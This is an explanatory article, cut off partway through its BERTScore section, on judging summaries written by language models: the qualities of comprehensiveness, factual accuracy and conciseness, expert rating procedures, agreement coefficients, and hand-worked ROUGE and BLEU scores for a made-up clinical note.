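# Expert ratings and automatic metrics for judging summaries written by language models

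## Three qualities of a summary and two ways of judging them

A summary is a shorter text that keeps the important content of a longer one. Large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict and write words, now summarise medical records, meetings, patents and scientific papers, and someone has to decide whether the summaries are good enough to use. Subject experts can read and score them, or a computer can calculate a score without anyone reading them.

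In studies of summary quality, the source is the text or set of texts to be summarised. A reference summary is a summary written by a person and used as a standard of comparison. A system is any model or person that produces summaries, and an item is one source together with all its summaries. For example, in *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) gave 30 patient records to six language models, so they had 30 items, six systems and 180 summaries to judge.

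### Why a good summary is hard to recognise

Which details are important depends on who will read the summary. The Moscow summaries were for radiologists about to describe a CT scan of the abdomen, and one was criticized for describing the patient's heart condition and its treatment in detail, which a cardiologist would have wanted. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review of medical studies, makes the more general point that nobody can tell whether a clinical summary is relevant unless its purpose and audience are defined.

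Readers given the same task disagree about which parts of a text matter. For *HighRES* (2019), ten people per article marked the important parts of 50 articles. Their choices varied a great deal, which the researchers attributed mainly to honest differences of opinion. Wording varies too. *References Matter* (2025) used three collections in which several people had summarised the same text, and scored each person's summary against the others with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. The averages were 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 out of 100. Such low scores show only that people phrase things differently, but the *HighRES* result suggests that they also pick different content. A reference summary is therefore one of many acceptable answers, and a model's summary can differ widely from it without being worse.

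### One note and four summaries

The clinical note below is made up, and serves as the source for an example.

> A 77-year-old man was driven to the clinic by his daughter. He has had abdominal pain for three days. His temperature is 36.6 °C. He wears reading glasses and takes an anticoagulant. An abdominal ultrasound has been requested but not yet done.

An anticoagulant is a drug that slows blood clotting, so any doctor planning a procedure needs to know about it. Someone taking over this patient would want five things from the note: he is a man of 77, he has had abdominal pain for three days, his temperature is 36.6 °C, he takes an anticoagulant, and the ultrasound is requested but not yet done. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *UniSumEval*, call such a unit a key fact, meaning a concise sentence with a single key piece of information and at most two or three entities (people, things,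 places). A doctor's reference summary contains all five:

> A 77-year-old man has had abdominal pain for three days. His temperature is 36.6 °C. He takes an anticoagulant. His doctor has requested an ultrasound, which is not yet done.

Three systems now summarise the same note. Candidate A has every key fact, in its own words, plus two sentences that the next doctor does not need:

> The patient is a 77-year-old man. His daughter drove him to the clinic. His belly has hurt for three days. His temperature is normal at 36.6 °C. He wears reading glasses. He takes a blood thinner. The ultrasound the clinic ordered is still pending.

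Candidate B is short and correct, and leaves out the temperature and the ultrasound:

> A 77-year-old man on an anticoagulant has had three days of abdominal pain.

Candidate C follows the reference word for word except for one number:

> A 77-year-old man has had abdominal pain for three days. His temperature is 39.0 °C. He takes an anticoagulant. His doctor has requested an ultrasound, which is not yet done.

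The mistake in C comes from one of the Moscow summaries, which gave a temperature of 39.0 °C for a patient whose record had 36.6 °C. A doctor who believed this reading might look for an infection that the man does not have.

### Comprehensiveness, factual accuracy and conciseness

Comprehensiveness is how much of the source's important content the summary contains. Factual accuracy is whether what the summary says is true. Conciseness is how free the summary is of unimportant or repeated content. Lee and colleagues measure comprehensiveness as the percentage of key facts that a reader can infer from the summary, factual accuracy as the percentage of its sentences that are factually correct, and conciseness as the percentage of its sentences that match at least one key fact. The three candidates score as follows on these measures.

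| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness: key facts present | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Factual accuracy: correct sentences | 6 of 6 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| Conciseness: sentences with a key fact | 4 of 6 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |

C loses points on all three rows because of one wrong number, the temperature. The false temperature is an error, the true one is missing, and the sentence containing the mistake matches no key fact. C still scores higher than B on comprehensiveness and higher than A on conciseness. Counting gives every key fact the same weight, although a doctor would consider some more important than others.

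Specialists tend to divide each quality into specific faults. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), raters took points off correctness for misinterpretation and invented content or citations. They took points off completeness for missing concepts or key references, and off conciseness for unnecessary information, repetition and excessive length.

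Conciseness has the least settled meaning of the three. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, define it as avoiding content that is not important. Under the guidelines in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), raters instead check for unnecessary repetition and verbosity. Candidate A repeats nothing and its sentences are short, so a rater using the second definition might take off very little, but a third of it is waste under the first. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting minutes, annotators judged conciseness by deciding, for each fact in the model's minutes, whether the writer of the reference had thought it worth recording. This makes conciseness easier to judge, but it treats that writer's selection as the right one when many are possible.

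### The same quality under other names

Anyone who compares two studies has to translate first.

| Quality | Other names | Names for the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | completeness, coverage, recall, informativeness, relevance, main ideas | omission |
| Factual accuracy | faithfulness, consistency, correctness, attribution | hallucination |
| Conciseness | | redundancy, verbosity |

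The table is only a rough guide, since the same word can cover different things. *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* uses "relevance" to mean coverage of important information. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, a follow-up to the Moscow study, Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) use the word for nearly everything, giving a summary full marks for relevance if it answers the request, includes all key aspects and is accurate. "Consistency" varies too. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, found that one widely used benchmark defines it as agreement with the source, but that its definition also covers whether the summary reproduces all the facts, so an omission can count as an inconsistency. The biomedical assessment checks consistency against the reference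 summary, so a true detail missing from the reference may look like a mistake.

Scales can also be reversed. Borisov and colleagues give 5 points for "redundancy" to a summary with nothing superfluous in it, so a high score means little redundancy. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for medical summarization studies, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. With definitions this loose, it is hard to know how much of that range comes from differences between the models.

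### How the qualities pull against each other

Adding a sentence to a summary never makes it less complete, but it can make the summary less concise and can introduce an error. Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, measured the conflict between completeness and conciseness by giving one small Llama model different instructions. When told to put completeness first, the model averaged 0.73 for completeness and 0.52 for conciseness. When told to put conciseness first, it averaged 0.57 for completeness and 0.76 for conciseness. These averages leave out summaries that scored perfectly on both (8% under the first instruction and 22% under the second), so they somewhat overstate the conflict.

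Length can also reduce accuracy. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided long summaries into five equal parts and checked each part against the source. When a Llama model with 8 billion parameters summarised texts of about 8,000 tokens (word pieces), the average support score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. Three of the four models showed such a decline; the exception was Mistral. All four are small or old by now, so the size of the effect may be different in current systems.

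A better model can partly avoid the trade-off between completeness and conciseness. Zhou and colleagues compared 28 models and found that reasoning models, which work step by step before answering, were usually both more complete and more concise than similar models without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.7% for completeness and 83.4% for conciseness, against 60.1% and 75.8% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. R1 was slightly less faithful, at 95.7% against 96.2%. So the trade-off is strongest when comparing shorter and longer summaries from the same model, and much weaker when comparing summaries from a good model and a poor one.

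### Agreement with the source and truth in the world

Most studies test factual accuracy by checking whether the source supports the summary. This narrower test is usually called faithfulness, and a statement that fails it is called a hallucination. A statement can be true even if the source doesn't support it, or false even if the source does.

A summary can be unfaithful to its source and still be true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) separated hallucinations that distort something in the source from those that add something the source does not contain. Candidate C distorts the source. If candidate B also mentioned that anticoagulants make bleeding more likely, that would be a correct addition. Such harmless additions were rare in 2020, when over 90% of the content that systems added was wrong. They are now common enough that *FaithBench* (2024), a collection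 of hallucinations by newer models, has a separate class for "benign" ones, alongside "questionable" and "unwanted". One of the Moscow summaries contained an unwanted hallucination, attributing alcohol abuse to a patient whose record did not mention any.

Conversely, a summary can be faithful to its source but false because the source is wrong. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, planted diagnoses in hospital records, each phrased as an open possibility that the rest of the record did not support, and had language models summarise the records. The main model repeated the planted diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it was not. It nearly always called the diagnosis "possible", as the record did. Standard quality scores did not change. A doctor who reviewed 24 of the cases thought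 that only 14 of the planted diagnoses were truly unjustified, so the exact rates deserve some caution. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the doctor expected five of the seven to cause unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Checking the summary against the record would not have caught them, because the record contained the same diagnoses.

The summary of another Moscow record is an in-between case. The record contained a referral for an ultrasound, and the summary reported the ultrasound as "not performed". That may be literally correct, but a reader could conclude that nobody had asked for one.

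### Expert raters and automatic metrics

An expert rater has professional knowledge of the subject, such as a radiologist who scores summaries written for radiologists. Experts usually read the summary alongside the source and score each quality, often from 1 to 5. Borisov and colleagues credit them with a grasp of the whole text and a deep understanding of the field, but note that they are expensive, slow and inconsistent. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* that human evaluations typically cover only 30 to 100 summaries because reading takes so long. But Dai and colleagues point out that most earlier studies, especially of news, use "expert" to mean someone with experience in summarization or language technology, who may have no special knowledge of the text's subject.

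An automatic metric is any score that a computer produces without a person reading the summary. Many metrics compare the summary with a reference, either by shared words, as ROUGE does, or by similarity of meaning, as BERTScore does. Others check it against the source. An LLM judge is a language model that receives the summary with a list of criteria and returns a score. *References Matter* surveyed summarization papers from recent language technology conferences and found ROUGE in 79% of them and BERTScore in 44%. Automatic metrics are appealing because they work at scale. Zhou and colleagues used them to score 50,400 summaries, far more than any panel of specialists could read. But a metric can rank a flawed summary above a correct one. In the example, C matches the reference except for one number, so a metric that counts shared words will score it well above A, which has no errors.

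### Measuring agreement between the two

To find out whether a metric can replace experts, researchers have both score the same summaries and calculate a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. It is close to 1 if the metric gives high scores where the experts do, around 0 if the two sets of scores have no consistent relation, and close to −1 if the metric gives high scores where the experts give low ones. The coefficient measures only whether the scores rise and fall together, so a metric that always scores summaries exactly one point higher than the experts do still has a correlation of 1.

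Three correlation coefficients are in common use. Pearson's measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line. Spearman's replaces the scores with ranks and measures how well the ranks match. Kendall's is the share of all summary pairs that the metric and the experts put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

The choice of correlation coefficient can change the figure a good deal. Suppose experts give summaries A, B and C overall marks of 5, 4 and 1, and a metric gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1. Both sets of scores put C far below the others, but they rank A and B in opposite orders. Pearson's coefficient is 0.92, mainly because of the large gap between C and the rest. Spearman's is 0.50. Kendall's is 0.33, because two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is reversed. A Pearson figure from one study is therefore not comparable with a Kendall figure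 from another, even when both are described as "correlation with experts".

It also matters whether researchers correlate scores for individual summaries or for whole systems. An item-level correlation uses individual summaries and shows whether the metric can identify a bad summary of a particular patient. For a system-level correlation, researchers average each system's scores over all the items to see whether the metric and the experts rank the systems alike. With six systems, as in Moscow, a system-level coefficient is based on six pairs of numbers.

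## Collecting expert ratings and checking that the experts agree

A high correlation with expert ratings means little if the ratings are poor. Their quality depends on whom researchers ask, what they hide from the raters, what form the answers take and how they handle disagreement. Researchers make these decisions before anyone reads a summary.

### Choosing the experts and the reader they stand for

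In SummEval, a widely used collection of 1,600 news summaries, three experts with a background in summarization research and five crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement for such scores, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Among the experts, *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.798 for consistency with the source and 0.398 for relevance, meaning whether the summary keeps the important content. Between experts and crowd workers, alpha was never higher than 0.247. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that the crowd workers also rated the four criteria almost interchangeably, while the experts distinguished between them. Studies that score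 several qualities separately therefore need raters who can tell them apart.

SummEval's experts know about summaries, which may be enough for judging news, but medical texts are harder for outsiders to judge. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025) asked four medical experts and two people without medical training to choose the better of two summaries. The untrained pair had trouble finding factual mistakes in long documents, so the researchers excluded those documents from the comparison. On the shorter texts, the pair's choice matched the experts' in only 38% of cases. The experts prioritized clinical accuracy, while surface detail and fluent wording often swayed the untrained pair.

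Seniority may matter less. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference between the scores given by junior doctors and those given by doctors with at least ten years of experience. The comparison covered 48 summaries, which may be too few to detect a modest difference.

Raters also need to know whose needs the summary should meet. In the same study, they judged summaries as a doctor about to see a patient for the first time would. If a specialist has advised the family doctor to arrange a bone density scan, a summary for the family doctor must mention it. Leaving the scan out is a smaller fault if the specialist has already ordered it, because the family doctor doesn't need to act.

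Experts' time and patience are limited. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) spent 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts grew tired of repetitive tasks, and some struggled to write evaluation criteria because they knew little about AI. The team eventually wrote the criteria with the experts.

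### Hiding the author and shuffling the order

A rater who knows which model wrote a summary may let the model's reputation influence the score. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues removed the models' names. They also randomized the order of the two summaries, because order can matter a lot. When GPT-4 judged the same pairs, swapping the summaries changed its verdict in about a quarter of cases. Randomizing stops such effects from favouring one system, but doesn't remove them.

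If a machine also scores the texts, raters should not see its scores. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an experiment on workplace documents, raters did not see the machine's scores or know which experimental group each document came from. Researchers can also check that raters are reading carefully. For *LLM-ReSum* (2026), raters had to reach good agreement on practice tasks before they started, and one item in ten was a hidden test with an obvious answer, such as an accurate summary next to one with clear hallucinations.

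Blinding raters to a summary's source takes little effort, though they can still recognize a model by its distinctive style. Blinding also makes the rating task less like clinical work, where a doctor usually knows that a machine wrote the summary and may read it more or less warily as a result.

### Scores, comparisons and deductions

A scale from 1 to 5 gives each quality its own score and shows whether a summary is good, not just whether it is better than another. But one doctor may give a 3 where another gives a 4. Croxford and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing every point on the scale. For accuracy, 5 means every statement can be traced to the notes, and 2 means the summary has one major falsification or fabrication. Candidate C, with its false temperature of 39.0 °C, would get a 2.

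Even a carefully described rating scale can fail to cover some summaries. On the thoroughness scale, 3 means the summary omits one fact that matters for the patient's care, and 2 means it omits one such fact plus several that are merely useful to know. Candidate B omits the pending ultrasound, which the next doctor has to follow up, and the normal temperature, which is useful to know. Neither description fits one omission of each kind, so two conscientious doctors could reasonably give B different scores.

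Choosing the better of two summaries is simpler than scoring each one, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that raters often agree more when they compare than when they score. But the better summary may still be unfit for use. The number of pairs also grows quickly as systems are added. Six systems make 15 pairs for every source, or five if one system is the baseline and the others are compared only with it.

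An overall preference can also hide that a summary is better in some ways and worse in others. The raters in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* scored and ranked six summaries of each text, one by a person and five by models. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower on coherence than those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest this is partly why earlier studies based on overall preference found models competitive with people.

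Raters can also start from full marks and take off points for each fault, as the headache specialists did. This records what was wrong with every summary, but someone has to decide how many points to take off for each type of fault, including how many missing references are as bad as one invented result.

### Rating alone or settling on one answer

Raters can resolve disagreements through discussion. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), three raters scored 700 summaries of product information on seven qualities. When their scores differed by two points or more, they discussed the summary until the gap was at most one point. Average agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.86, though some increase was inevitable because the procedure required raters to close large gaps.

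Discussion can correct a rater's misreading, but it can also let the most stubborn rater decide the score. A study should collect and report the scores from before the discussion, because only those show how far independent readers agree. Chen and colleagues' two untrained raters gave only a joint answer, so we can't tell how often the two disagreed. A study can also skip the discussion and use the average or median of the raters' scores, as Haldar and colleagues did with SummEval's three experts.

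### Key-fact scoring step by step

Key-fact scoring replaces one broad judgment with many small ones. *FineSurE* (2024) has a language model make them, but people can follow the same steps:

1. List the key facts in the source.
2. Check every sentence of the summary against the source and mark it correct or wrong.
3. For each key fact, mark every sentence from which a reader could infer it.
4. Turn the counts into percentages for factual accuracy (correct sentences), comprehensiveness (key facts covered) and conciseness (sentences with a key fact).

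For the clinical note with five key facts, step 3 gives these matches:

| Key fact | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 77 | sentence 1 | sentence 1 | sentence 1 |
| Abdominal pain for three days | sentence 3 | sentence 1 | sentence 1 |
| Temperature 36.6 °C | sentence 4 | none | none |
| Takes an anticoagulant | sentence 6 | sentence 1 | sentence 3 |
| Ultrasound requested, not done | sentence 7 | none | sentence 4 |

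Candidate A has seven sentences, not six as counted earlier. Two of them, about the daughter and the reading glasses, match nothing, so A's conciseness is 5 of 7, or 71%. A's other percentages, and those of B and C, stay the same.

These figures can be traced to particular sentences or facts, unlike a bare rating of 4 out of 5. But they depend on how the writer divides the text into sentences. If A included the sentence "He wears reading glasses and takes a blood thinner" and mentioned the daughter in the same sentence as the man's age, all five of its sentences would contain a key fact. Its conciseness would rise from 71% to 100% with the same content. If C were written as one sentence, its accuracy would fall from 75% to 0%. Counting also ignores how serious an error is. C's 75% looks respectable, but the same mistake gets 2 out of 5 on Croxford and colleagues' scale.

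### Crowd workers with machine help

Experts aren't always needed for small yes-or-no questions. For UniSumEval, Lee and colleagues used crowd workers to judge 2,025 summaries by nine models of 225 texts from nine fields. They chose texts that had caused at least one model to hallucinate, so the error rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. GPT-4 Turbo drafted the key facts, three other models voted to remove weak ones, and crowd workers approved 2,509 of the remaining 2,673. Three workers then checked each of 8,133 summary sentences for errors, and others checked 101,013 pairs of key facts and sentences for matches.

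Checking a sentence against a source of several thousand words is hard, so software highlighted the source sentences most similar to that sentence. Workers also saw a language model's verdict on the sentence and the reason for the verdict. In a trial, alpha was 0.28 with highlighting alone, 0.55 with the verdict added, and 0.63 with the reason added as well. One task in five had a known answer, to catch workers who simply copied the model's verdict. For the whole collection, alpha was 0.60 for finding errors and 0.58 for matching key facts.

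In the trial, seeing the machine's label made the workers agree with each other more, but this doesn't show that they became more accurate. In the full collection, they rejected the machine's label in only 4% of 24,399 judgments. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, later had two language technology specialists re-examine 624 of the sentences and agree on the correct labels. Measured against these, the workers' labels had a balanced accuracy of 80% (the average of their accuracy on faulty sentences and on correct ones). Of the workers' wrong labels, 95% matched the machine's. Some sentences may have misled both the machine and the workers, but the jump in agreement once workers saw the machine's label suggests that they often copied it.

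Min and colleagues changed UniSumEval's procedure for their own collection, MSumBench, which covers six fields in English and Chinese. Workers saw an argument that the sentence was faithful and an argument that it was not, each written by a language model, followed by a review with a tentative verdict. UniSumEval's workers had seen one verdict with a reason. Balanced accuracy rose to 93%, while agreement stayed about the same, with an alpha of 0.58. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of sentences, so easier material could explain part of the gain.

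MSumBench also uses different categories of key facts for different fields, such as research findings and treatments for medical literature, and proposals and decisions for meetings. The categories come from patterns in existing reference summaries, and the researchers acknowledge that experts in each field could improve them. The two specialists preferred the new lists of key facts to UniSumEval's in 75% of comparisons. Agreement on matching key facts was 0.79, but the workers again saw a single machine verdict, so some of that agreement may also come from copying it.

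### An instrument for clinical summaries

Croxford and colleagues' scoring form, the PDSQI-9, has nine items for judging a summary of a patient's notes. They adapted it from an older form for judging notes that doctors write themselves. A panel of nine people, including three doctors, two software developers and two data scientists, worked in three rounds. The panel first compared the old items with the known weaknesses of language models, dropped two items that others already covered, and added one on citations and one on stigmatizing language. Next they wrote the definitions and scales. Finally, three senior doctors tried the form, and the panel revised it until all three accepted the wording.

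The items on accuracy, thoroughness and succinctness correspond to factual accuracy, comprehensiveness and conciseness. The other items cover citations, usefulness, organization, clarity, synthesis (whether the summary draws the facts together) and stigmatizing language. Accuracy here means faithfulness to the source, so a summary that repeats a doctor's mistake loses no points.

To test the form, the researchers produced 200 summaries, each covering three to five notes about one patient. GPT-4o wrote half of them, and two smaller models wrote the rest. To vary the quality, the researchers told the models to make mistakes in many of the summaries. Seven doctors then gave 779 ratings. The paper's figure of 779 summaries counts each summary once for every doctor who rated it. Junior doctors needed a median of 11 minutes per rating, so the ratings took roughly 140 hours in total.

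A factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together, found four factors that explain 58% of the variance in the scores. The largest factor combined citations, organization, succinctness and usefulness, and explained 23% of the total variance. (The paper gives 39%, which is this factor's share of the explained variance.) Clarity, accuracy and thoroughness each mostly formed a separate factor. This suggests that doctors can judge accuracy, thoroughness and succinctness separately. But the researchers gave GPT-4o a random mix of good and bad instructions for each summary, which probably made these qualities vary more independently than they would in ordinary summaries.

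Summaries of longer notes scored lower. The correlation between note length and score was −0.31 for thoroughness, −0.20 for succinctness and −0.19 for organization. These correlations are weak, and even for thoroughness, length accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in scores. The doctors also disagreed more about thoroughness when the notes were long. Lee and colleagues saw a similar pattern in UniSumEval, where alpha for finding errors was 0.78 on lifestyle texts averaging 66 words and 0.42 on medical papers averaging 3,220. Raters in a study that uses short sources may therefore agree more than they would on real records.

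### Measuring agreement by hand

Suppose two doctors score five summaries of mixed quality, and then five that are nearly all good.

| Summary | Mixed: doctor 1 | Mixed: doctor 2 | Good: doctor 1 | Good: doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Percent agreement is the share of summaries with identical scores. It is 3 out of 5, or 60%, in both sets. It treats a one-point gap the same as a four-point gap and doesn't correct for agreement by chance.

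Krippendorff's alpha does both. It is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. In the version for scores with equal steps, observed disagreement is the average squared gap between the two doctors' scores for the same summary, which is (0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.4 in both sets. Expected disagreement is the average squared gap across all pairs of the ten scores, regardless of summary or doctor. In the mixed set this is 5.78, so alpha is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 5.78 = 0.93. In the good set, eight scores are 5 and two are 4, so expected disagreement is only 0.36 and alpha is −0.13.

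The doctors differed by exactly the same amount in both sets. Alpha is far lower in the good set because the summaries are nearly equal in quality, so a one-point disagreement is as large as any real difference between them. A low alpha on excellent summaries therefore doesn't prove that the raters were careless, but it does mean that the scores are little help in deciding which summary is better.

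The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between summaries. In the mixed set, the summaries' average scores are 5, 4.5, 3, 1.5 and 1, with a variance of 3.125. The differences between the two doctors' scores imply an error variance of 0.25 in a single score, and half that, 0.125, in the average of two. Subtracting 0.125 from 3.125 leaves a variance of 3.0 from real differences between summaries. The ICC is 3.0 ÷ (3.0 + 0.25) = 0.92 for one doctor and 3.0 ÷ 3.125 = 0.96 for the average of both.

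The average is more reliable because the doctors' individual errors partly cancel out. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), a rule known as the Spearman–Brown formula. This matters for reading the PDSQI-9 results. Croxford and colleagues report an ICC of 0.867, which they call strong, and an alpha of 0.575, which they call moderate. But the ICC is for the average of five doctors. Working backwards with the formula gives the reliability of one:

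| Item | ICC, average of five | ICC, one doctor (calculated) | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succinct | 0.911 | 0.67 | 0.663 |
| Thorough | 0.793 | 0.43 | 0.421 |
| Accurate | 0.791 | 0.43 | 0.394 |
| Comprehensible | 0.500 | 0.17 | 0.146 |
| Overall | 0.867 | 0.57 | 0.575 |

For a single doctor, the two coefficients are nearly equal. A hospital that adopts the form and has one doctor score each summary should expect a coefficient of about 0.57 overall, and less for accuracy and thoroughness. Clarity has the lowest coefficients, and the summaries also varied least on it, with a median score of 5 and no scores of 1. Averaging scores cannot correct mistakes that all the raters share, such as those copied from a machine.

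Other coefficients treat lopsided scores differently. Lee and colleagues used Gwet's AC1 to measure workers' agreement on whether to approve key facts, because the workers approved nearly all of them, and got 0.88. If 94% of all answers are "yes" and two workers agree on 90% of the facts, alpha is about 0.11 and AC1 about 0.89, so the 0.88 is not comparable with their alphas of about 0.6. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, a single set of ratings produced an ICC of 0.56, an alpha of 0.46 and a weighted kappa (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.21, so an agreement figure is nearly useless without the name of its coefficient.

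### Four experts and GPT-4

Chen and colleagues' four experts compared 246 pairs of summaries, one by Llama 2 and one by GPT-3.5, and could declare a tie. All four gave the same answer on 19.2% of pairs. The 54% agreement "among groups of 3 experts" reported in the paper's abstract is the share of pairs on which at least three of the four agreed. Any particular group of three was unanimous on about 28% of pairs. If all four had guessed at random, they would all have agreed on 4% of pairs, and at least three would have agreed on 33%.

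The experts probably disagreed partly because some summaries were hard to tell apart. They were unanimous in 12% of cases in one set of short patient questions, where their combined verdict was usually a tie. They were unanimous in 28% of cases in one set of longer answers to health questions.

The paper reports that GPT-4 matched at least one expert in 83% of cases. This is an easy standard, because the more the experts disagree, the more answers count as a match. A program that picks one of the three possible answers at random will match an expert a third of the time when the experts are unanimous, two thirds of the time when they give two different answers, and always when they give all three. The published figures don't show exactly how often each happened, but they put the random program's score between 60% and 76%. By the same reasoning, an expert matched at least one of the other three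 experts in 68% to 91% of cases.

GPT-4 did much worse against stricter standards. It matched the experts' majority verdict in about 51% of cases, and individual experts' verdicts in 37% to 51%. The fairest test in the paper leaves out one expert at a time and compares how well GPT-4 and that expert predict the verdict of the other three. GPT-4 scored 47% and the left-out expert 45%, a difference far smaller than the margin of error, so GPT-4 did about as well as an expert.

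## Computing automatic scores and what each can detect

Most automatic metrics compare a summary with either a reference summary or the source, and this choice largely determines which faults they can detect. A metric that uses only the reference can't verify whether an extra detail is true, while one that only checks the summary's statements against the source misses omissions. The three candidate summaries of the clinical note are good test cases because A is padded, B has omissions and C gives a false temperature.

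### Counting shared words with ROUGE

ROUGE, a family of metrics from 2004, counts the words or phrases that a summary shares with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words and gives three figures:

- Precision = shared words ÷ words in the summary
- Recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both texts.

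We score the candidates by hand, ignoring capitals and punctuation and counting "77-year-old", "36.6" and "°C" as one word each. The doctor's reference summary then has 30 words. Candidate A has 44 words and shares 17 of them with the reference: "is" and "his" (twice each), "a", "77-year-old", "man", "has", "for", "three", "days", "temperature", "36.6", "°C", "he", "takes" and "ultrasound". Candidate B has 13 words and shares all but "on" and "of". Candidate C shares all its words except "39.0".

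| ROUGE-1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 17 of 44 (39%) | 11 of 13 (85%) | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Recall | 17 of 30 (57%) | 11 of 30 (37%) | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| F1 | 46% | 51% | 97% |

The summary with the dangerous mistake scores about twice as high as each of the two correct ones. Summary A scores lowest, although it is the only one with all five key facts, because "belly", "blood thinner" and "pending" don't match the reference's words for the same things. Software that splits words at hyphens and decimal points gives slightly different figures (50%, 54% and 94%) but the same order.

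ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. The words need not be adjacent, although an OpenAI tutorial on evaluating summaries describes the match as contiguous. B mentions the anticoagulant before the pain, while the reference mentions the pain first, so B's F1 falls from 51% on ROUGE-1 to 33% on ROUGE-L.

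ROUGE recall gives some indication of how comprehensive a summary is, and ROUGE precision of how concise it is, provided that the reference contains the right content and the summary uses the same words. Neither measures factual accuracy. Summary C would lose as many points for saying "ordered" where the reference has "requested" as it does for giving the wrong temperature.

### BLEU and its penalty for short texts

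BLEU is a metric for machine translation that researchers also apply to summaries. In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) based it on precision for sequences of one to four words. They left out recall because they compared each translation with several references. If the references say "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", a good translation should use one of the three adverbs, not all of them.

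Without recall, a very short text can get a perfect score. The translation "of the" has a precision of 100% if both words occur together in a reference. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty. If the text has *c* words and the reference has *r*, the penalty is 1 when *c* is larger than *r*, and otherwise e^(1 − *r*/*c*). The complete formula multiplies this penalty by the geometric mean of the four precisions (the fourth root of their product):

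BLEU = penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

For C, the precisions are 29/30, 27/29, 25/28 and 23/27, because the wrong number prevents one word, two pairs, three triples and four sequences of four words from matching the reference. C has as many words as the reference, so the penalty is 1 and BLEU is 0.91. For B, the penalty is e^(1 − 30/13), or 0.27. B shares no sequence of four words with the reference, so its fourth precision is 0, which makes its BLEU 0.

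The table gives the remaining scores, treating each summary as one continuous run of words.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 28% | 29% | 93% |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 43% | 33% | 97% |
| BLEU | 18% | 0% | 91% |

BLEU can give a correct summary a score of zero, which suggests it is unsuitable for single short texts. Papineni and colleagues designed it for whole collections, where they expected differences in wording to cancel out, and warned that scores for individual sentences often differ from human judgments. BLEU scores also depend on the number of references. On about 500 sentences, the same human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two, so scores from studies with different numbers of references aren't comparable.

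### Comparing meanings with BERTScore

Word counts can favour the wrong text when a good one uses synonyms. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the reference "people like foreign cars" as an example. BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore avoids this by comparing meanings in three steps:

1. A language model such as BERT turns every token in both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context.
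2. The program calculates the cosine similarity between every token in the reference and every token in the summary. It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.
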